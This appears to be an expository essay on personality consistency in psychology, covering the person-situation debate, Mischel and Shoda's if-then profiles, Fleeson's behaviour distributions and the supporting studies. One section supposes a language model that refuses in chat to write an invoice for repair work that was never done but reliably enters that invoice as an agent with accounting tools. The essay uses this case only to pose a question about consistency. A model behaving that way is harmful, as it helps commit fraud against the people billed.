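# If-then profiles and behaviour distributions as tests of personality consistency, in people and in language models

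## What it means to be consistent

Personality consistency is the degree to which a person's behaviour follows a recognisable pattern across situations and over time. Studies show that people don't behave much the same everywhere, so psychologists have argued for almost a century about what the pattern is. Two theories came out of this debate. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, propose that each person has a stable pattern of which situations bring out which behaviours. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, proposes a stable distribution, meaning how often a person acts at each level of a trait over many occasions. Under either theory, someone can act very differently at work and at home and still have a consistent personality.

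The same question now comes up for language models. Developers use a single model both as a conversation partner and as an agent that operates software, and it can behave differently in each role. Whether that makes the model inconsistent depends on which meaning of "consistent" is used, and the psychologists' debate is a good way to learn to distinguish the meanings.

### The person-situation debate

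On the traditional view, a trait is a disposition that a person keeps across situations. A student who is more conscientious than her classmates should act more conscientiously than they do in the classroom, at home and on the playground. Psychologists test this cross-situational consistency by observing a group of people in two situations and correlating their behaviour in one with their behaviour in the other. A correlation near 1 means that people keep their rank order, while a correlation near 0 means that a person's rank in the first situation does not predict their rank in the second.

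Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May looked for consistent behaviour across situations in their studies of deceit and moral character in schoolchildren (1928), and found low correlations. A year later, Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp, with daily records of how extraverted each boy was in 21 situations (for example, how much of the time he talked at table or played alone). The average correlation between situations was about .14. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recalls that Newcomb was shocked by the result and eventually left personality research for social psychology.

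Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* (1968) turned such results into a crisis for personality psychology. Mischel reviewed the studies up to then, including Hartshorne and May's, and found that correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another were no higher than about .3 to .4. Squaring .4 gives .16, so even with a correlation of .4, the differences between people in one situation account for only about a sixth of the differences in another. Many colleagues read the book as an attempt to discredit their field. The person-situation debate that followed, over whether the person or the situation matters more for what people do, ran through the 1970s and into the 1980s.

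Defenders of traits had two main replies. Seymour Epstein (1979) argued that single actions are the wrong thing to look at. One evening's talkativeness depends on mood, company, tiredness and luck, and these influences tend to cancel out in an average over many occasions. An old formula from test theory, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the size of the effect. If single situations correlate at *r* on average, then an average over *k* of them correlates with an average over *k* comparable ones at

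*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With Newcomb's correlation of .14 and his 21 situations, the formula gives 2.94 / 3.80, or about .77. With a correlation of .3, it gives .90. The same data can therefore yield both low and high correlations, so the two do not contradict each other. Fleeson had people rate their own behaviour several times a day and found that their average in one week typically correlated at around .9 with their average in another. He concluded that the situationists had been right about behaviour at a given moment and the trait psychologists about behaviour over the long run.

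The other reply was that a correlation of .4 is not small. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, supports this by comparing traits with situations. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted the results of classic experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, into correlations. The effects were between .36 and .42, so these famous situations predicted behaviour about as well as traits were supposed to at their best. The chapter also translates a correlation of .40 into a prediction that is right 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. This is a bit generous, because it assumes that trait and behaviour are both two-way splits which themselves correlate at .40. If they are bell-shaped scores that correlate at .40, and each is then cut at the middle, the figure falls to about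 63 per cent. The comparison with Milgram does not depend on this figure, but it shows only that situations are no better as predictors, and a reader may still find both weak.

Epstein's reply does not address consistency across situations. A week's average combines parties, lectures and bus rides, so its stability over time is no evidence that a person is consistent from one situation to another. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) measured the two separately. For six weeks, 42 students at the University of Illinois wore watches that went off at two random moments a day, and each time they recorded how they felt and what they were doing, producing 3,512 reports. The researchers then compared work with recreation, company with solitude, and novel situations with typical ones. Single reports were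 seldom very consistent, but averages tended to be both stable over time and consistent across situations, so averaging did help with the cross-situational consistency that Epstein's critics cared about. However, the data were self-reports, largely of feelings, which Diener and Larsen had reason to expect would be more consistent than overt behaviour. Habits in using the rating scale explain little of the result, since correcting for them and for the wish to look good lowered the three-week stability of positive feelings only from .79 to .76.

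Mischel had a different objection to averaging. He asks the reader to imagine two people with the same average level of aggression. One bullies people he has power over and is friendly to people who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. If each keeps to his pattern month after month, the pattern can hardly be measurement error, but the average doesn't show it.

### Four things called consistency

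Much of the debate came from people using "consistent" to mean several things. The invented scores below show how talkative three people were, on a scale from 1 to 7, in four situations in each of two weeks.

| Person | Week | Party | Seminar | Family dinner | Queue | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomas | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
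| Tomas | 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ida | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ida | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

All three have an average of 4 in both weeks. By Epstein's measure they are equally talkative and perfectly stable.

Consistency can mean *the same behaviour everywhere*. Ruth passes this test, and Tomas and Ida fail it badly. Real people are not much like Ruth. Most of the evidence concerns the Big Five, the broad traits that personality psychologists most often use to describe how people differ: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and openness to experience (sometimes called intellect). A questionnaire can ask how someone is in general or how they are acting right now. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, differences between people account for between 48% (extraversion) and 58% (agreeableness) of the variation in these momentary ratings.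 The rest, around half, comes from the same person scoring differently at different moments, plus some measurement error.

Consistency can also mean *the same rank order everywhere*, which is cross-situational consistency as Hartshorne, May and Newcomb measured it. Rank order describes a group, so a person's rank can change even when their behaviour doesn't. In week 1, Ruth is the quietest of the three at the party and the most talkative in the queue because the other two change. Rank order can also stay the same when everyone's behaviour changes, as when three people each score three points lower in a seminar than at a party.

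Sources disagree about how well people keep their rank relative to others across situations. Fleeson writes that the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar, but W. W. Norton's textbook chapter says the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in line at the motor vehicle office. At a correlation of .4, Fleeson's claim is more accurate. For bell-shaped scores, the more talkative of any two guests at the party also talks more in the seminar about 63 times in 100, and in a room full of guests, the chance that the same person is the most talkative both times is well under half. The textbook's claim needs a higher correlation, which some behaviour may well have, since the chapter also reports that expressive habits such as gesturing or talking loudly carry over between situations better than goal-directed behaviour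 such as trying to impress someone.

Another kind of consistency is *the same profile each time*. A situation-behaviour profile is one person's row of scores across the situations, and it is consistent if the row comes out the same when measured again. Tomas passes this test because his two weeks correlate at 1, though he fails on sameness of behaviour and on rank order. Ida's two weeks correlate at about −.04, so knowing her first week doesn't help predict her second. Ruth also repeats herself, but her scores don't vary across situations, so a correlation can't be calculated. The table uses raw scores for simplicity. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue, so a raw profile can be stable for reasons that aren't specific to the person. Mischel and Shoda therefore score each person against what is normal in each situation.

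Smartphone use provides a real example, with apps in place of situations. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* draws on 28,692 days of phone use by 780 people. Each daily profile recorded either how often someone opened each app or how long they used it. Two profiles from the same person were far more alike than two from different people. Using how often people opened their apps, a statistical model trained on six days of each person's behaviour picked the right person out of the 780 in 35.8 per cent of cases, whereas guessing would succeed about once in 780 tries.

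Last, consistency can mean *the same distribution each time*, which depends only on how often each score turned up, not on which situation it went with. Ida is consistent in this sense, with one 7, one 6, one 2 and one 1 in each week. Tomas is too, with the same four scores, so nobody could tell them apart from the distributions alone, although he is entirely predictable from the situation and she is not predictable at all.

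A person's distribution depends on both their profile and how often they meet each situation. If Tomas repeats his profile exactly and meets his four situations in the same proportions, his distribution must also repeat. If he instead spends the second week going to parties and skips the seminar, his distribution moves up while his profile stays the same. Ida's case shows that a distribution can repeat even when the profile does not.

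In a study at a midwestern American college that Mischel describes, students' behaviour varied a good deal from one type of situation to another but was stable within each type. Students who were more stable within types of situation saw themselves as more consistent, and how much they varied between types made no difference, so Tomas would probably call himself consistent.

### The same model in conversation and at work

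A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. In the chat setting, the model can only reply in text, so the person has to carry out any resulting action in the world. Before the conversation starts, the company that offers the service usually adds a system prompt, which is often invisible to the user and gives the model standing instructions about its role, its tone and what it should decline.

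In the agentic setting, the model pursues a task over several steps by making tool calls. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names an operation and supplies the details, such as "send email" with an address and a message. Software around the model detects the format, carries out the operation and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another call or a closing report. So a refusal in chat and an action in the agentic setting are the same kind of output from the same program. They differ in the text that comes before them (a system prompt for an agent, descriptions of the tools, the results so far) and in what the software does with them.

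Suppose a model always declines when a user asks it in chat to write an invoice for a repair that nobody carried out. The user's firm then connects the same model to its accounting software and gives it a list of twelve tasks. The ninth is to enter that invoice, and the model always does.

This model is inconsistent if consistency means the same behaviour everywhere. Judging its rank-order consistency requires testing other models in both chat and tool work, because they may all be laxer with tools, and this one may be the strictest in each setting. Its if-then profile is as stable as Tomas's, but if every model has the same profile, that stability is not specific to this model. The distribution of its behaviour is also stable as long as the firm keeps the same mix of conversation and tool work.

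To judge whether a person is consistent, Mischel and Shoda would look for a stable if-then profile, and Fleeson for a stable distribution of behaviour. But a man who condemns cheating at dinner and cheats at the office every week is stable in both ways, and most people who knew of it would say that he contradicts himself. If a model reliably refuses something in chat but reliably does it with tools, does it have a consistent character, or does it contradict itself?

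## Testing for a stable if-then profile

When personality tests failed to predict what people would do in a particular situation, researchers tended to blame the tests. Mischel (2009) recalls reading many such apologies in articles and dissertations, and finding that nobody questioned the underlying theory, which treated variation between situations as noise. Mischel and Shoda count a recurring pattern of variation as part of the personality, so they needed to explain how an unchanging personality could produce changing behaviour. They also needed a way to distinguish a person's own pattern from chance and from what everybody does.

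### A fixed network with changing results

Their explanation is the cognitive-affective processing system, or CAPS. (In 1995 the third word was "personality"; Bay Path University's *Rotter and Mischel*, a textbook chapter, records the later change of name.) In CAPS, a personality is a network of thoughts and feelings. Its units are of five kinds:

- *Encodings* are the categories in which a person puts themselves, other people and events.
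- *Expectancies and beliefs* concern how the social world works, what an action will lead to and whether one is able to carry it out.
- *Affects* are feelings and emotions, along with the bodily reactions that belong to them.
- *Goals and values* include the outcomes that a person wants to avoid.
- *Competencies and self-regulatory plans* are the things a person can do and their strategies for doing them.

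People differ in how easily each unit becomes active. For example, some people take an ambiguous remark as an insult more readily than others. Other theories of the time already allowed for this, but Mischel and Shoda added that people also differ in the links between their units. Activity in one unit can raise activity in another (an excitatory link) or lower it (an inhibitory link).

Their example is a patient waiting for the results of medical tests. Something about the situation activates the encoding "this is a threat to my health", which activates anxiety. The anxiety makes the patient look for more signs of danger, which strengthens the encoding. The encoding also activates a belief that nothing can be done, which leads to more anxiety and an expectation of bad news. The anxiety and the expectation activate defensive plans, which produce the patient's behaviour. A second patient could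 have the same units but a weak link between the threat encoding and anxiety, and might sit and read a magazine.

The links stay the same as the patient goes from the clinic to the office to a party, but each situation activates different units, so the behaviour changes. Mischel and Shoda illustrate this with two people who get irritated for opposite reasons. The first gets irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her. The second is happier alone, and gets irritated when people tell him personal stories. People rarely start personal conversations in situation A but often do in situation B, so she is irritable only in A and he is irritable only in B. They swap ranks between the two situations, even if they are equally irritable overall.

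In this theory, the important parts of a situation are its psychological features, meaning the properties that affect how the person responds. If someone spills milk on an adolescent in the cafeteria queue, for example, the adolescent may take it as teasing and respond accordingly. Moods and memories can also be features. This limits how well an observer can predict behaviour, because a person never enters the same office twice in quite the same state of mind.

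The network is a psychological description, so two units need not occupy separate places in the brain. A link means only that one thought or feeling tends to bring on or suppress another. Bay Path University nevertheless counts brain scans as support for CAPS, because some of the same regions are active when people feel pain and when they watch someone else in pain. Such scans are weak support, since they don't show whether anyone's links are stable or differ from other people's.

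To check whether a network of this kind could produce stable profiles, Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people. Each situation had two of six possible features, which gives 15 situations. Each feature raised or lowered the input to four units, and a unit switched on if its total input was above zero. The units that were on then raised or lowered a fifth unit, which stood for friendly behaviour. The people differed only in the weights of these connections. Mischel and Shoda drew each weight at random from a bell-shaped distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) and then kept it fixed. Each person went through all 15 situations twice, with some random noise in their behaviour each time.

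The paper gives the weights for one of them, Person 1, so we can work through the calculation for two of the situations, leaving out the noise.

| Features present | Input to unit 1 | Input to unit 2 | Input to unit 3 | Input to unit 4 | Friendly behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 4 | 0.26 (on) | −0.48 (off) | 0.97 (on) | 1.40 (on) | 0.20 + 1.07 + 0.55 = 1.82 |
| 1 and 5 | −0.71 (off) | 1.34 (on) | −0.46 (off) | 0.09 (on) | −0.56 + 0.55 = −0.01 |

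Person 1 is very friendly in one situation and neutral in the other, with exactly the same weights.

Over the 100 simulated people, profile stability (the correlation between a person's first and second profiles) averaged .66, and 90 of them had a stability above .20. Mischel and Shoda point out that this average depends on how much noise they put in. For example, the variance of Person 1's 15 scores is about 0.44 without noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, which adds a variance of 0.09 in each run. Two runs should therefore correlate at about 0.44 / 0.53, or .83, which matches the stability the paper gives for Person 1. If the noise had twice the standard deviation, the correlation would be about .55, so the .66 average is not evidence of how stable real people's profiles are.

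Some simulated people were friendlier than others on average across the 15 situations, although no unit in the network stood for friendliness as a trait. Person 1 averaged about 0.95, whereas the design makes 0 the expected score for a randomly drawn person, because two units that strongly promote friendly behaviour happened to switch on in most situations. A stable average therefore doesn't prove that a person has an inner quantity of friendliness, since a set of if-then links can produce that average as a by-product. The simulation shows only that this could happen, and a trait theorist could write another program in which a friendliness unit produces the stable average.

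The simulation was also easier to analyse than real data because its weights were random and centred on zero, so the situations had no systematic effect shared by all 100 people. Real situations, such as the party and the queue, do have a shared effect, and a study of real children has to remove it first.

### The summer-camp procedure

The main evidence comes from a six-week study by Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. They first identified which features of situations mattered to the campers. Earlier researchers, including Newcomb, had defined situations as places and activities, such as the dining hall. Even if a child behaves consistently in the dining hall, knowing this does little to predict how the child behaves elsewhere. Teasing happens in the dining hall, on the playground and in the cabins, so a finding about teasing applies to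 all of them.

The researchers asked children and staff to tell them everything about particular campers, and taped the answers. They picked out the phrases that qualified a description, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". A cluster analysis, which sorts similar items into groups, showed that these phrases differed mainly in whether the interaction was positive or negative and whether the other person was a child or an adult counsellor.

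From this the researchers chose five situations. Three were negative: a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child; an adult warned the child; and an adult gave the child time out from the group's activity. Two were positive: a peer approached the child in a friendly way, and an adult praised the child. Observers unobtrusively followed each camper for an average of 167 hours and recorded the child's behaviour whenever one of the five situations came up.

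The researchers then standardised the scores within each situation. They took each child's rate of a behaviour such as verbal aggression, subtracted the average rate of all the children in that situation, and divided by the standard deviation. A score of 0 means that the child is as aggressive as the average camper in that situation, and a score of 1 means one standard deviation more aggressive. Standardising removes the normative situation effect, the part of the change between situations that all the children share. The invented figures below show why this is necessary, using the percentage of occasions on which each of two boys responded with verbal aggression.

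| Situation | Group average | Standard deviation | Leo | Leo, standardised | Sam | Sam, standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer teases | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 30 | −1 |
| Adult warns | 20 | 10 | 40 | +2 | 10 | −1 |
| Adult gives time out | 24 | 8 | 32 | +1 | 16 | −1 |
| Peer approaches | 6 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 14 | +2 |
| Adult praises | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | +1 |

On the raw percentages, Leo's and Sam's profiles correlate at .53, mostly because both boys, like everyone else at the camp, are more aggressive when a peer teases them than when an adult praises them. On the standardised scores, the correlation is −.78. Compared with other children, Leo is unusually aggressive towards adults who discipline him, and Sam towards people who are nice to him.

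The same problem arises whenever researchers correlate profiles, such as when they test whether two people judge a third person in the same way. *A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008) explains how to distinguish overall similarity, normativeness (how closely someone resembles the average person) and distinctiveness. *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, a later review, warns that profiles are easy to misread unless researchers separate the sample's averages from the individual's deviations from them. The camp study separates the two by standardising.

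Finally, the researchers split each child's encounters with each kind of situation into two non-overlapping samples, computed a profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. This separates the child's own pattern from chance, because chance deviations in one sample should not recur in the other.

It helps to write down what the procedure leaves over. Zuroff (2021), in *Beyond trait models of self-criticism and self-compassion*, divides variation in behaviour into differences between people's average levels, normative effects of situations, and signatures, which are the interactions between person and situation. There is also chance. Once standardising has taken out the normative effects, let *P* be the variance due to average levels, *S* the variance due to signatures and *E* the variance due to chance. Then, roughly,

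cross-situational consistency = *P* / (*P* + *S* + *E*)

profile stability = *S* / (*S* + *E*).

If *P* and *S* are both .3 and *E* is .4, people's rank order correlates only .3 across situations, while the stability of their profiles is about .43. The formulas also show that any increase in *S* makes profiles more stable but lowers the correlation across situations. Shoda had reached the same conclusion in his 1990 doctoral thesis.

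If signatures didn't exist, *S* would be zero, and so would the average profile stability. Mischel and Shoda report these averages for the camp:

| Behaviour | All five situations | Three negative situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 |
| Physical aggression | – | .32 |

All four averages in the first column are significantly above zero. Physical aggression has no figure over the five situations because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise, and standardising scores makes no sense when nearly every child scores zero.

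The two children Mischel and Shoda use as illustrations resemble Leo and Sam. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, and below average when a peer made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, when a peer made a friendly approach, and was not particularly aggressive after a warning. Child 9's profile had a stability of .89, and Child 28's had a stability of .49.

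The children's profiles for verbal aggression and compliance are as stable as before when only the three negative situations are included (second column of the table). This suggests that the children distinguished between a peer's teasing, a warning and time out, each in their own way, and did not differ only in how they responded to pleasant and unpleasant treatment in general. That simpler explanation is more plausible for whining, where stability falls from .28 to .08, which is not significant. The .20 for prosocial talk is not significant either.

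### How much the camp coefficients prove

These correlations are modest, and critics could make the same objection to them that Mischel made to trait correlations in 1968. The correlation of .47 for verbal aggression means that one profile accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in the other, and for prosocial talk the figure is under 4 per cent. But Epstein's point about averaging applies to profiles as well, so it would be unfair to compare a profile from half a summer with a trait score that averages over everything. If each sample contains half of a child's summer, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the correlation between profiles from two whole summers as 0.94 / 1.47, or about .64, for verbal aggression and about .32 for prosocial talk.

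The small number of situations is a more serious problem, because a correlation over five points is very unreliable. If both of a child's profiles were pure noise, they would still correlate at .49 or more about one time in five, and at .89 or more about one time in fifty. So the figure for Child 28 is no real evidence that this child has a signature, and in a whole camp one would expect a few children to match Child 9 by luck. With only three situations, a third of purely random pairs of profiles would correlate at .5 or more. Luck averages out over many children, so the group averages are convincing evidence that signatures exist among these children. The individual figures are mostly unconvincing, and showing that a particular child has a signature would take more situations, or a third and fourth sample.

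The result also depends on the comparison set, the people against whom each child is measured. Suppose Leo had gone to another camp, where the average child met 40 per cent of warnings with verbal aggression. His standardised score for warnings would be 0 instead of +2, even though he had behaved the same way. If every child at a camp had Leo's raw profile, all of them would be completely predictable, but none would have a signature. The size of the set matters too, because in a set of only two children, one always scores as far above the average as the other scores below it, and their standardised scores stay the same however far apart the children are. Since a signature describes how someone differs from a particular group, judging how predictable that person is also requires the raw profile.

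Standardising also doesn't show whether a stable pattern comes from the child or from the child's surroundings. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* distinguishes the situations a person actually meets (contact) from how the person interprets them (construal). The camp observers recorded that an adult had warned a child, but warnings can differ. If one counsellor disliked Child 9 and gave harsher warnings all summer, Child 9's profile would be stable, but an average child in the same position might have had the same profile. Mischel and Shoda accept that children can face lastingly different situations. One child gets plenty of praise, teasing and warnings, while another is constantly bullied by peers and rarely deals with adults. They treat such differences as a further part of individuality, since people help to create their own situations, but the camp data don't show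 how much of a child's profile would stay the same with a different counsellor.

Mischel and Shoda say that a person's behaviour will not vary in a stable way across situations whose features mean nothing to that person. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. The low figures for whining, for example, could mean that children have no signature for whining, or that the researchers picked the wrong situations for it. The researchers sensibly took the features from the campers' own descriptions before measuring anything, which gives the positive results more weight. It strengthens the negative results less, because features that matter to campers in general may not matter to a particular child.

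### Tests in students and adults

The 1995 paper also draws on Mischel and Philip Peake's study of 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota. They observed the students repeatedly over a semester, recording how conscientious they were in the classroom, the dormitory, the library and elsewhere. Other undergraduates at the college had suggested which situations and behaviours to include. Students who saw themselves as more consistent tended to behave more stably within types of situation. This finding contradicted the prediction of Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen (1974) that people who see themselves as consistent on a trait would behave more consistently across situations.

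Mischel and Shoda reanalysed these data and calculated the stability of each student's situation-behaviour profile. Stability averaged close to .5 among students who saw themselves as consistent in conscientiousness, but was trivial among those who saw themselves as inconsistent. Mischel and Shoda conclude that people judge their own consistency correctly, but that they are judging the stability of their pattern rather than whether they behave the same way across situations. This explanation is attractive, but it comes from a reanalysis of old data with two fairly small groups. If stability was trivial for everyone who saw themselves as inconsistent, then a good part of the sample had no measurable if-then signature for conscientiousness. On this evidence, many people have such signatures for some kinds of behaviour, but they are not a general law of personality.

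*Behavioral signatures at the ballpark* (2009) applied the camp method to adults in an ordinary setting. Researchers unobtrusively observed youth baseball coaches and compared their behaviour when their team was winning, losing, or in a tied or close game. Most coaches had stable and individually distinctive profiles for how much support and instruction they gave. These profiles were also better than overall rates of behaviour at predicting whether players liked their coach. Because observers recorded the behaviour, the patterns could not come merely from coaches' beliefs about themselves. But each profile covered only three game situations, even fewer than the camp profiles did, so the finding that most coaches had stable, distinctive profiles warrants some caution.

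In newer studies, researchers have largely replaced the short profile with a slope. They ask people several times a day about their situation and behaviour, then calculate how strongly each person's behaviour rises or falls with some characteristic of the situation. One person may become much more extraverted as situations become more sociable, and another only slightly. Psychologists call these slopes contingencies. They don't depend on three or five fixed situations, and every report contributes to them. Kuper, Breil and colleagues' *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states* used data from five studies with 952 participants and 32,052 reports, or about 34 per person. It described situations by eight characteristics, including duty, adversity and sociality, and behaviour by the Big Five. People's contingencies differed substantially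 and the differences were moderately reliable, much as in the camp study, which had a far smaller sample.

The numbers are larger, but the same person now reports both the situation and the behaviour. Someone in a bad mood may describe a meeting as hostile and themselves as disagreeable, and the two ratings will be correlated even if the meeting was friendly and the person polite. Niclas Kuper raises this problem himself in the description of *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a DFG project that began in 2024 (the DFG is Germany's main public research funder). He notes that almost all work on contingencies relies on a single method, often self-report.

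One remedy is to show everyone the same situations. *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions* reports two online studies, with 622 and 818 participants, which used 62 pictures of situations and 62 videos filmed from a first-person perspective. Since everyone saw the same material, differences in what people encounter, such as a harsh counsellor or an easy life, could not explain why they responded differently. The interaction between person and situation was still large, and contingencies still differed considerably from person to person. However, the studies show how people respond to a scene on a screen, and people may behave differently when they are in it.

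In the same two studies, the Big Five traits explain little of the large interaction that the researchers found. If the signatures were just several traits at work in different situations, so that an anxious, sociable person is quiet in an exam and lively at a party, people's Big Five scores should predict how they respond to particular characteristics of situations. These effects were sometimes significant but very small. Narrower traits might do better, but anyone who favours that explanation would have to say which ones.

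*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) has a laboratory part that also keeps the situations roughly constant. 189 people attended six weekly online group sessions that followed a fixed protocol, and they answered short questionnaires about every 15 minutes. How people saw the situation at a given moment was still associated with how they were behaving. This fits the central role that CAPS gives to encodings, although each person again rated both the situation and their own behaviour.

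The other part of the study followed 1,596 people in everyday life. Some of the links changed in strength or reversed depending on who people were with, where they were and what they were doing. Such changes make it hard to sum up a person in a short list of if-then rules, but we would expect them from a CAPS network. In the 1995 simulation, Person 1's friendliness in a situation with feature 5 is about 0 if the other feature is feature 1, about 0.5 if it is feature 2, and about 1.1 if it is feature 4. No single rule describes how friendly this simulated person is "if feature 5", even though the network never changes. A test that varies one feature at a time, or always presents a feature with the same other features, can therefore find a rule that is stable within the test but fails when the rest of the situation changes.

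## Testing for a stable distribution of behaviour

A test for if-then profiles can fail because the researchers picked the wrong situations. Fleeson's test needs no list of situations. Researchers sample a person's behaviour at many moments of everyday life and count how often the person acts at each level of a trait. The person is consistent if another sample of moments gives about the same counts.

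### From ratings to a distribution

The counts come from experience sampling, a method in which people report on themselves repeatedly, in their normal surroundings, at or close to the moment they are describing. It dates from 1977, when Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and two colleagues proposed using pagers to sample what people experience in daily life. *Experience Sampling Methods* (Conner, Tennen and colleagues, 2009) describes the later variants. Some studies ask for reports at random times, some at fixed times, and some after a particular kind of event, such as a social interaction. Someone who answers five times a day for two weeks produces 70 reports.

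In a typical study of the kind Fleeson describes, participants carry handheld computers for a few weeks. Several times a day they rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each of the Big Five traits describes what they are doing. Each rating measures a personality state, which is how far someone's behaviour shows a trait at one moment. Researchers disagree about how long that moment is, and *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* lists studies in which it ranges from the current activity to the past week. Shorter periods make a better test, because to rate a whole week people have to average from memory, much as they do on an ordinary questionnaire.

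A person's ratings on one trait form a density distribution. The invented figures below show how often two people rated themselves at each level of extraversion, with five reports a day.

| Person | Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean | Spread | Skew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nora | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4.17 | 1.63 | −0.08 |
| Nora | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4.09 | 1.66 | −0.10 |
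| Paul | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 5.63 | 1.17 | −1.05 |
| Paul | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 7 | 5.54 | 1.10 | −0.55 |

The standard deviation measures spread, which is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the person's own mean. Skew measures lopsidedness. It is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and negative when there is a tail of unusually low ratings. Researchers also calculate kurtosis, which is higher when more of the variation comes from rare, extreme ratings.

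To measure stability, Fleeson splits each person's reports in half, calculates each statistic for both halves, and correlates the halves across all participants. Nora's and Paul's means and spreads barely change, but Paul's skew is nearly twice as strong in the first week as in the second. Most of that difference comes from his single rating of 2, without which the first week's skew would be −0.65. So it takes more reports to estimate the shape of a distribution than its mean.

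Researchers can also directly compare the two halves of one person's reports. Nora's mean falls by 0.09, but with 35 reports a week, chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.4, so there is no sign that she changed. Conner and colleagues point out that a significance test can work with a single participant, though the conclusion then applies to that person's other occasions and not to other people. Needing only one participant is a practical advantage over the if-then signature, which exists only relative to a comparison set.

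### The 2001 studies

*Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (Fleeson, 2001) reports three experience-sampling studies, each lasting two to three weeks. Fleeson reasoned that whole distributions would be worth studying only if people's states varied so widely that the mean left much of their behaviour undescribed, and if one state poorly predicted the next. The means would also have to be stable, as would at least one other statistic, such as the spread. Finally, something would have to predict the variation within a person, or it might be noise.

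The results met all these conditions. The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. To judge whether this was a lot of variation, Fleeson compared behaviour with emotion, which most people think of as changeable, and found that behaviour varied as much from moment to moment as happiness and distress did. Behaviour also varied more within the typical person than people's averages differed from each other. Later data don't always show this difference. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, variation within people and variation between them were about equal.

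Some of the variation within a person must be error, since someone who answers carelessly will also look variable. Fleeson therefore checked whether extraversion changed with the time of day and the number of other people present. It changed with both, much more strongly in some people than in others, and those who reacted more strongly also had a wider spread. So at least for extraversion, the spread partly reflects the individual reactions to situations that Mischel and Shoda look for in an if-then profile.

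Single states correlated only weakly, so the correlation of about .9 between weekly means comes from averaging, as Epstein described. With 35 reports a week, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a slightly higher correlation (.94 if single reports correlate at .3). But reports a few hours apart often share a mood, so they contain less information than independent ones, and some weeks really are different.

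Stable spread is the more surprising result, since averaging doesn't obviously produce it. Baird (2006), in *On the Measurement of Intraindividual Personality Variability*, notes that Fleeson's three-week figures for spread were often above .75. In a longer study by Baird, Kimdy Le and Richard Lucas, spread correlated at roughly .70 over six to nine months. A person's variability therefore seems to be nearly as stable as their average level.

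### Questionnaires and observers

A person's average state could be stable and still have little to do with their score on a personality questionnaire, because people may call themselves organised without often behaving that way. *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation* (Fleeson and Gallagher, 2009) combined 15 experience-sampling studies carried out over eight years, with more than 20,000 reports. Participants filled in trait questionnaires, then described their behaviour several times a day. Their questionnaire scores correlated with their average states at between .42 and .56.

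This is a good result for traits, but it applies to averages. *How Stable, Really?*, an article on fluctuations in personality and mood, describes single reports in these studies as well predicted too, but traits can correlate with single reports no higher than about .30 to .40. A trait's correlation with a single report is roughly its correlation with the average, multiplied by the square root of the share of variance that lies between people. The same article notes that there was more variation within participants than between them, which puts that share below a half. The resulting limit is almost exactly the ceiling that Mischel set in 1968, although it comes from data that Fleeson and Gallagher collected in support of traits.

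The correlations with averages are not always so high. *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, a study of 74 people, found .44 for conscientiousness but only .18 for agreeableness, which was not significant. With so few people, the true value for agreeableness could plausibly be between about −.05 and .39. The averages also included weeks in which the researchers had participants act more agreeably or more conscientiously than usual, which may have obscured differences between participants. The study justifies some caution about agreeableness, but it is far too small to outweigh 15 other studies.

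Self-image is a bigger worry, because a woman who thinks of herself as conscientious may say so on the questionnaire and again at every beep, whatever she is doing. Katherine Finnigan and Simine Vazire (2018) compared people's average states with their acquaintances' ratings of them. The averages matched those ratings less well than ordinary questionnaires did, and didn't add significantly to what the questionnaires already predicted. If 70 reports on actual behaviour can't improve on one general self-description, the reports probably partly measure how people see themselves.

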